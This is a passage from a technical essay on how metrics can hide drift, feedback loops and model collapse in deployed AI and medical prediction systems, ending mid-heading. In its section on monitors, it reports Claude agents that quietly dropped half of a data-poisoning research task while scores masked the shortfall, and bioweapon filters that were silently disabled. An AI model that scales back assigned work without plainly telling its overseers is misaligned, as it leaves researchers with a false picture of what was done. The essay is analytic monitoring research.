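Every model's retention fell as much between turns 20 and 30 as it did between turns 30 and 50. The decline per turn therefore halved, as it would if retention were levelling off. However, each drop was only one to three scenarios out of 40, so the apparent slowdown could easily be chance.

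Shorter tests can miss such a decline. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of length in conversations of 4 to 10 turns. The success rate changed by +0.53 percentage points a turn, with a standard error of 0.46, so the 95% interval runs from −0.37 to +1.43. GPT-5.4's loss of about 0.35 points a turn would fit inside that interval. *SEQUOR* (2026), which follows models for 50 turns, found that accuracy fell even when the user set a single constraint at the start and never changed it.

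However, models can retain facts through long conversations. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave models 12 facts, then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text at every turn. GPT-4o still had all 12 after 142 turns, when the test stopped for lack of time, and a DeepSeek model had them after 200. But the models had to summarise the session or answer a question about it at each turn, and GPT-4o often restated the facts word for word, so they kept reappearing in the recent text.

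In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested what models drift towards. They told seven models to play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. At ten points in these conversations, they appended test questions to the history so far. The models kept to their characters less and less, especially when users asked for help with ordinary tasks. Their answers became more like those of the same model with no character assigned, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. This looks like convergence to the model's default behaviour rather than to the character the user asked for.

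The longest real conversations come from Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*. They collected 57 sessions with coding agents, ranging from 28 to 2,484 user turns. At several points in each session, they copied the conversation, asked the copy something unrelated, such as its favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy. Another model scored the answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the impersonal style of an assistant. They measured drift as the gap between this score and the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

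The gap was already there a tenth of the way into the sessions, and it shrank slightly afterwards. Most tests used only a limited stretch of each session, which could have prevented drift from building up, but tests with the full text showed the same pattern. This is more persuasive evidence of levelling off than the regression, because the record is long and has a control. The size of the gap is much less certain. It averaged 0.165 points with the main judge, but five judges disagreed on whether it was positive. It also differed between models in tests from September 2026, at 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

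Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked three open models' internal activations along a direction associated with their usual assistant character. The activations drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, generally stayed steady in coding conversations, and sometimes moved back towards the assistant character in writing conversations.

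Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for resting points directly. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates began similarly, but each model's debates ended in its own region, which Ko and Geiping call "attractor-like". Selected debates returned to similar regions when repeated with other random seeds. When two different models debated, each shifted the other away from its usual region, some much more strongly than others. However, the endpoint is only the last response, so a debate that was still changing at turn 20 would also have one.

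### Disturbing the system on purpose

All of these studies would be easier to interpret if the researchers had pushed the conversation off course and observed the result. Doing so tests directly for asymptotic stability and helps to provide persistent excitation. Several experiments come close to doing this.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The agents' lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but they first had to pursue profit until they reached a set target, then return to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to it almost perfectly even after 64 steps of pursuing profit, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. All four models did worse after pursuing profit for longer. They were also better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones, so a metric based only on new purchases would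 have made the recovery look more complete than it was.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed practically no drift over 30 steps under pressure to abandon their goal. The researchers then gave these models the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. The steady readings in the 30-step test therefore did not show which models could recover from drift.

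When the inherited run included a 16-step detour, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. After a 32-step detour, only GPT-5.1 did. A team that tests recovery only at the start of a run could therefore greatly overestimate how well a model recovers.

A disturbance may also persist after someone tries to undo it. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then ask the model to ignore what the user had said. In the worst cases, the request had little effect. On one benchmark, Mistral-7B assigned the wrong answer a probability of 9% without pressure, 92% under pressure and 75% after the request.

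Shnaidman tested seven small open models on two benchmarks, giving 14 model-benchmark pairs. Asking the model to start afresh, withdrawing the claim or telling the model to check itself restored normal behaviour in only two or three pairs. Deleting the misleading turns worked in all 14. Deletion is a good repair, but it isn't evidence of stability, because it removes the disturbance by hand. A test of whether the model returns to normal by itself has to keep the misleading turns in the conversation.

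Shnaidman took one measurement after each repair, whereas *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) followed the return over several turns. Simulated users disclosed increasingly personal matters until turn 7, then went back to small talk for four turns, while a control conversation kept to small talk throughout. The difference in the model's behaviour between the two conversations shrank by about 0.01 a turn (95% interval 0.008 to 0.012). This measures the rate of return, but four turns are too few to show whether the difference would disappear.

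A team can test for a return to equilibrium by making two copies of a conversation early in a long run and adding a disturbance to one, such as a misleading claim or a few turns in the wrong style. Both copies then receive the same ordinary requests, and the team measures the gap between them at every turn. It repeats this with other conversations to average out the noise, then repeats the whole test late in the run.

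Suppose that a push moves the metric by 4s, where s is the scatter of a single reading. If 80% of the gap carries over from turn to turn early in the run but 95% does late in the run, the average gaps are:

| Turns after the push | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0s | 4.0s |
| 5 | 1.3s | 3.1s |
| 10 | 0.4s | 2.4s |
| 20 | 0.05s | 1.4s |

With 20 pairs of copies, the standard error of each average is about 0.3s, so the difference is obvious by turn 10. The undisturbed copies could have the same average throughout. Because the test runs on copies, it also does not affect real users.

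Measurements have to continue long enough for delayed effects to appear. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), researchers planted errors in the work of scientific agents. For two kinds of error, 74% and 58% of the resulting failures appeared only after at least two further turns, when the agent used the affected information. A gap of zero right after the push could therefore mean that the disturbance has not had an effect yet.

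The team should also try pushes of several sizes and kinds. A model may recover from a small push but not a large one, because it returns only from within its region of attraction, and nobody knows the shape of that region for a language model. Running the test with and without reminders would help settle the question that Dongre and colleagues raised. Reminders strengthen the return if they make the gap between the two copies close faster. If both copies improve but the gap closes no faster, the reminders have only moved the equilibrium level.

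## Retraining on data that the system has shaped

Retraining changes a model's weights, which stayed fixed in the experiments on long conversations. The new training data often depend on the model already in use. For example, Cursor retrains Composer on users' reactions to Composer, and OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT's users as a reward signal for GPT-4o.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. For a single video with prediction p, let the average watch time be

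outcome = m + e·p

where m is the watch time at a prediction of zero and e is the strength of the feedback. The platform retrains by setting p to the last average it observed:

p(t+1) = m + e·p(t)

The metric is the error, which is the observed average minus the prediction. If m is 0.1 hours and p starts at zero, two values of e give these results:

| Round | p with e = 0.5 | Error | p with e = 1 | Error |
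|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1998 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

With e = 0.5, the error halves each round and p converges to 0.2, where prediction and outcome agree. With e = 1, the error stays at exactly 0.1 while p grows without limit, so the diverging loop has the steadier metric. The first loop's convergence shows in its error shrinking by a constant factor each round.

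### Different loops with the same error

Retraining moves p by exactly the last error, so each error is e times the one before. Dividing one error by the previous one therefore gives e. Hardt proves a general version for whole prediction functions, in which three successive models are enough to determine the strength of the feedback. In the diverging loop, the ratio of successive errors is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and at that value no stable prediction exists.

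The calculation assumes that m and e stay constant. Suppose that e is 0.5 but the video is becoming more popular, so that m rises by 0.05 a round. The predictions are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and the error is always 0.1. The log is the same as with e = 1, but this loop is only following a real rise in demand and would settle within a few rounds if the rise stopped. To find out which loop it has, the platform could raise the prediction by 0.1 for a random sample of visitors and see whether they watch for 0.05 hours longer (e = 0.5) or 0.1 hours longer (e = 1).

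A loop that has settled can also produce a constant error. Hardt adds a penalty of δp² to the squared error that retraining minimises, which divides every update by 1 + δ. With e = 1 and δ = 1, p converges to 0.1. People then watch for 0.2 hours, so the error is still 0.1. The penalty stabilises the loop but leaves a permanent bias. If the feedback is equally strong for all videos, the predictions settle in proportion to each video's own appeal, so the platform still ranks the videos correctly.

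### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the general theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced. Their convergence theorem uses three numbers:

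- e, the sensitivity: changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most e units. (The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.)
- γ, the minimum upward curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters.
- β, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

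If two models each go through one round of retraining, the distance between them afterwards is at most eβ/γ times what it was before. When e < γ/β, the distance shrinks every round, and retraining converges from any starting model to a single equilibrium, which Perdomo and colleagues call a stable point. For the squared error in the video example, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is e < 1. With finite samples, they prove convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the stable point, and the proof requires weaker feedback and enough data in each round.

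They also show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is dropped. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1. The squared error is 1 every time, the worst possible value, so the metric stays constant even though the model's prediction flips in every round.

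A stable point is the best model for the data it produces, but a different model might have a lower error on the data which that model produces. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin and a feature X that is +1 or −1. With one choice of numbers, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + 0.1X + 0.3θX. The stable point is θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.3) = 0.143. When X is +1, that model predicts 64%, and heads comes up 64% of the time. The lowest squared error is at θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% but heads comes up only 67.5% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which lowers the squared error from 0.230 to 0.225.

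Perdomo and colleagues prove that when feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved, the stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model, is close to the optimal point, where the model has the lowest loss on the data it produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that with stronger feedback, the stable point can be the worst model available, even though retraining converges to it. For example, let the loss be θ²/2 − θz, where z averages 0.75θ when model θ is in use. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ converges to zero. But the model's average loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. Starting from θ = 1, each round raises the loss by less than the one before, and the loss levels off at its maximum.

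### Accurate predictions and worse outcomes

Prediction error also doesn't measure whether the outcome is good for the people concerned. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts but benefit most from radiotherapy.

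Suppose the two groups are equally large, and radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumours but makes no difference for slow-growing ones. The hospital monitors the model's AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates patients. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

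| | Before: everyone treated | After: only good forecasts treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC improves because the patients with bad forecasts now do even worse.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' main theorem assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that the new policy depends on a single yes-or-no feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, some models harm patients while their AUC holds level or rises. If doctors treat the patients with good forecasts, the treatment harms neither group, and no group's outcome is certain, the AUC cannot fall, whatever its starting value.

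The AUC can also rise when a model helps patients. If the hospital had previously treated no one, treating patients with good forecasts could raise the AUC by helping them. When doctors start giving an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, the AUC falls because the drug prevents some of the heart attacks that the model predicted. A team that withdrew the model because its AUC fell would be removing a model that helps patients.

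The theorem concerns AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match the observed rates, so that half of the patients with a 50% forecast survive. In the example, the hospital could notice that only 30% of these patients now survive. But good calibration is not a sign of success either, because Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment either changed no treatment decisions or changed them only where treatment has no effect.

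Retraining would remove the warning. The new model would predict a 30% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from them, and 30% of them would survive. The model would then be calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and further retraining would leave it unchanged, a state Perdomo and colleagues call a stable point.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar risk with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model gives stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of survival and doctors therefore never offer them ECMO, nobody will notice when better machines could save them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, though this leaves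 less data. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This measures the benefit to patients directly, without relying on the model's accuracy.

### Fitting a model to its own samples

A generative model can shape its training data more directly, by producing them. The simplest case is a bell curve. Each generation draws 100 samples from the previous generation's curve and fits a new mean and variance by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the samples most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because the sample mean lies slightly closer to the samples than the true mean does, the fitted variance is on average 1% too low. After k generations, with the original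 variance set to 1,

expected variance = 0.99ᵏ

The mean takes a random step each generation, with a variance of one hundredth of the current variance. Adding up these steps gives

variance of the mean's position = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

| Generations | Expected variance | Typical distance of the mean from the truth | Typical size of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.80 | 0.061 |
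| 300 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.00 | 0.0007 |

The distances are in units of the original standard deviation. The outputs vary less and less, and each version differs less from the one before, as the system converges to a single value that is typically a full standard deviation from the true mean. The low variance is a symptom of this failure, but on a dashboard it could look like the system is settling down.

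The expected variance also overstates how much variance a typical run keeps. After 100 generations, the median run has only about 13% of its original variance, but a few runs that keep much more raise the average to 37%. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses a version that corrects the 1% bias. The expected variance then stays at its original value forever, but the variance of each run still goes to zero with probability 1, so averaging over many runs would hide the collapse. After 1,000 generations, a typical run has about 0.004% of its original variance left.

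Suresh and colleagues find that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so collapse could take very long with large datasets. Rare items disappear first. If a model only learns how often each word occurs, a word that drops to zero never returns. A word that appeared 1,000 times in the original text will almost certainly survive 100 rounds of retraining, but one that appeared ten times is guaranteed only about a 10% chance.

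*Context Collapse* (2026) shows that increasing the sample size each generation keeps the variance from shrinking to zero only if the sample size grows faster than linearly. With 100, 200, 300 samples and so on, the proportional losses are about 1/100, 1/200, 1/300. This is the harmonic series divided by 100, so the losses add up without limit.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), and called it model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare parts of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that hardly resembles the original, often with much lower variance. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and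 repeated the process.

Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. They also predicted real text less well. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly. But these runs also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping the original data. The models generated text by beam search, which favours likely sequences and may have caused some of the narrowing.

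### Keeping real data in the mix

A small share of real data stabilises the bell-curve example. If 10 of the 100 samples in each generation are fresh and real, the expected variance settles at 95% of the original, and the mean's typical distance from the true value settles at 0.22. Each generation keeps only 90% of the previous error in the mean, as in the earlier series x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t). Without real data, the mean is a random walk with shrinking steps.

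Developers can also keep the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original real data instead of replacing them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, bound the error for bell curves. If the pool starts with 100 real samples and every later sample is synthetic, the typical error in the mean never exceeds 0.14, compared with 0.80 after 100 generations in which new data replace the old.

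A bounded error may still never disappear. In each round, the newly added real samples make up some share of the whole pool. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, for a developer who cannot tell real samples from generated ones, the fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if these shares add up to infinity. With batches of equal size, the batch added in round t makes up about 1/t of the pool. If 10% of every batch is real, the shares add up to about a tenth of the harmonic series, which is infinite, so the fitted curve converges.

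Convergence can be extremely slow, though. Hardt calculates that, with unlimited data in each batch, the error in such a pool shrinks in proportion to t^(−r), where t is the number of rounds and r is the share of real data. With a real share of 10%, the error falls by only 7% between rounds 100 and 200, and doesn't reach half its round-100 level until about round 100,000. A team could easily mistake this for a loop that has settled at the wrong value. Turgeman and Tirer find that, with finite samples, the mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is synthetic, and arbitrarily slowly as the synthetic share approaches 100%.

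A loop can also look settled while much of its error remains. Hardt analyses loops that discard old data and train each round on a mix of fresh real data and the latest model's output. If the real share in successive rounds is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error shrinks towards zero. If it is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error levels off at half its initial size. When the real share reaches 1/100 in the first loop and 1/10,000 in the second, the latest round removes 0.01% of the initial error in the first and 0.005% in the second. The second loop is changing less, but 50.5% of its initial error remains, compared with 1% in the first.

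*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data vanishes. The results differ partly because the synthetic data come from different sources. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they come from a distribution that differs from the real one. If 10% of the data come from a source whose mean is wrong by 1, the overall mean will be wrong by 0.1 no matter how much data there is. In the loops studied by Hardt and by Turgeman and Tirer, the synthetic data come from the current model, so they improve as the model does. A developer who trains on the output of another company's older model may be closer to the pessimistic case.

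It is also uncertain how far the reassuring results extend beyond simple models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data avoids collapse under standard statistical assumptions, but it also constructs artificial cases where those assumptions fail and collapse is arbitrarily fast. In language-model experiments, *SIGMA* (2026) found that outputs narrowed mildly but steadily over 50 generations, even though training restarted from the same base model each time. Restarting resets the weights but not the whole state, because the synthetic data carry over.

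A metric that counts only the size of a rare category can miss a loss of variety within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator on mixtures of real and synthetic pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its reference level. When the researchers perturbed synthetic images between rounds, some images of other items crossed into the bag category while typical bags became less typical. These changes can offset each other in the total, as with the two user groups whose error rates changed in opposite directions.

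## Deployed systems whose metrics looked normal

OpenAI ran into a version of the retraining problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on ChatGPT users' reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the metrics generally looked good. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, raised no serious concern. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update.

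The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

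The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so most of the checks could not detect it. The A/B tests were worse, because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward signal, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A more sycophantic model could therefore earn more reward in training and then also do better in the tests. Only the expert testers had evidence that depended on neither those ratings nor a fixed set of prompts.

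### Three bugs and one average

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's answers, although the models' weights had not changed. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, give the details:

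| Fault | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disturbed the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The routing fault hit a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% of them in its worst hour, on 31 August.

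Users noticed the problems first, but their reports initially looked like normal variation. Each bug had its own symptoms and rate, so the reports did not point to a single cause. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had identified the causes and deployed a mitigation for each. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

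Averaging helps explain the gap, as does Claude's ability to recover. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, points out that the routing was "sticky", so once a session went to the wrong server, it kept going there. Some users repeatedly got worse answers while most noticed nothing. Suppose a misrouted request succeeds 70% of the time instead of 80%. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 1.6 percentage points. If the fault hit 1% of requests, the rate would have fallen by 0.1 points.

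An engineer might compare a sample of requests from before the fault with an equally large one from during it, and raise an alarm if the success rate has dropped by more than two standard errors. For a 90% chance of an alarm, each sample would need about this many requests:

| What the engineer compares | Fall in success rate | Requests per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests only | 10 points | 340 |
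| All requests, worst hour | 1.6 points | 13,500 |
| All requests, 1% misrouted | 0.1 points | 3.4 million |

Separating the requests by server would make the fault easy to find, but only if someone thought to do it. Anthropic's engineers also had limited access to conversations that users had not reported. This protected privacy but kept the engineers from seeing examples that could have suggested the right grouping. Status pages often average in the same way. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice from 27 October, states that the availability metrics combine all subscription tiers, models and error types.

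### Claude Code in spring 2026

Half a year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, all of which had gone through testing:

| Change | In effect | Days | Result of tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Slightly lower intelligence, much less delay |
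| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Passed code reviews and automated tests |
| Limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | 4 | No regressions in several weeks |

Anthropic started investigating in early March. At first it could hardly distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says the fixes were possible because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

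With the first change, Anthropic misjudged what users wanted. Its tests had accurately shown a small loss of intelligence, and the company judged that the shorter waiting time was worth it, but users disagreed.

The second change should have deleted Claude's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, it repeated the deletion at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive. A test that runs a new session without a long break never triggers this bug. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff, and finding the cause took more than a week.

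The bug left a trace outside the quality metrics. Servers cache recently processed text so that they don't have to process it again, and the repeated deletions made the cached text unusable. Anthropic believes that this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A chart of cache failures in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug before any quality score did, much as the position of Flight 006's control wheel indicated a problem that the roll angle did not show.

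The third change told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, at most 100 in its final answer. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One bad result among many could be chance, but that is less likely when two models show the same drop. If 3% means three percentage points, a 90% chance of detecting the drop would require about 3,800 tasks per version by the calculation above, so a suite of a few hundred tasks would usually have missed it.

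### Monitors that had stopped working

A dashboard can also look normal because no data reaches it. Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in its August 2026 Risk Report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

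One setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Reviewers therefore saw no flagged traffic from these platforms, just as they would have if the classifiers were working and nobody was misusing the model. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends telling the two cases apart by regularly sending a known violation through the filter and checking that it raises an alarm.

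The commentary also summarises a failure in a research project, where the monitoring worked but measured the wrong thing. Several Claude agents were looking for data that seemed harmless to monitors but would make a model misbehave, and a program scored the datasets they submitted. One agent became uneasy about the task. It stopped looking for new techniques, continued to refine old ones, and recorded this decision in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents followed its example.

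The agents had given up half of the assignment, but the scores continued to follow their normal trend, evidently because the datasets were still good enough to score well. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes this as a failure of process more than of alignment, since Claude had reason to hesitate over such a task. That may be right, but the researchers still believed for three days that the agents were doing the whole assignment.

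The Risk Report describes a third failure, longer-lasting than the other two. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data let them through for several model generations. Anthropic discovered this only while investigating worrying behaviour in a recent model.

### A habit that grew from release to release

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains a case closer to gradual drift, in which the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. No evaluation score fell and no training metric jumped. Each mention was harmless, and nobody had a metric for such mentions.

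In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Because the words had been rare, the new level did not look alarming. About four months after the first check, a larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted the analysis that led to the cause.

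The cause was a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, a style users could choose. In 76.2% of the training datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response in other styles. This concentration was hard to see in the overall rate.

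The habit of mentioning creatures spread beyond the Nerdy style. During training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also uses some of its models' answers as examples in later training, and it found many mentions of creatures in the examples for GPT-5.5. This is a retraining loop in which a reward makes the habit more common, answers containing it enter the next dataset, and the next model starts with more of it.

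OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Retiring the personality had not undone its other effects. OpenAI's staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding tool, and added an instruction to suppress it.

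The increase came in steps, with each new model, and there were too few models to tell whether it would have levelled off. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered the training data. This habit is trivial, but comparing each release with its predecessor would work the same way for a slow increase in a harmful habit, if anyone had thought to count it.

### Medical models that still rank patients correctly

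EuroSCORE is a formula that predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital during or after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reviews how it performed in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and EuroSCORE predicted 5.6%, or 1.4 times the actual rate. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%, or 2.7 times the actual rate.

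The c-statistic, the standard measure of such a model, stayed good, remaining between 0.79 and 0.85. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the same as the AUC. If a model doubles every forecast, from 4% to 8% and from 10% to 20%, it still ranks patients in the same order, so the c-statistic doesn't measure this kind of error. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* therefore measures calibration separately.

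At national level, noise would not have hidden the gap between predicted and actual deaths, even in the first year. If the operations were spread evenly over the ten years, there were about 31,700 in the first. EuroSCORE would have predicted about 1,780 deaths and there would have been about 1,300, a gap of more than eleven standard deviations. The gap would have been harder to detect at a single hospital with 500 operations a year. EuroSCORE would have predicted 28 deaths there in the first year and there would have been about 20 or 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten years later, it would have predicted 38 deaths and there would have been 14.

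The error also weakened any safety check that relied on the forecasts. By 2011, a hospital whose patients died at twice the national rate would have had a mortality of 5.6%, still below the predicted 7.6%. The forecasts were too high because the formula still reflected the risks of an earlier period, before surgery became safer.

Researchers eventually replaced the formula with EuroSCORE II. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) tested the new version on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The c-statistic was even better, between 0.82 and 0.89 in each three-month period, but observed deaths were between 50% and 95% of the predicted number. This overprediction is mainly a persistent error, because the study does not report that the gap grew steadily.

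Models that learn from data have the same weakness. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also describes models, including neural networks, that researchers developed on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict kidney injury. Up to 2012, their c-statistics stayed around 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with such injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

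Ranking can fail too. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt commercial models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested them on hospital records. One model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, close to guessing. A hospital that tracked that AUC would have seen the drop.

### Ageing in simulated deployments

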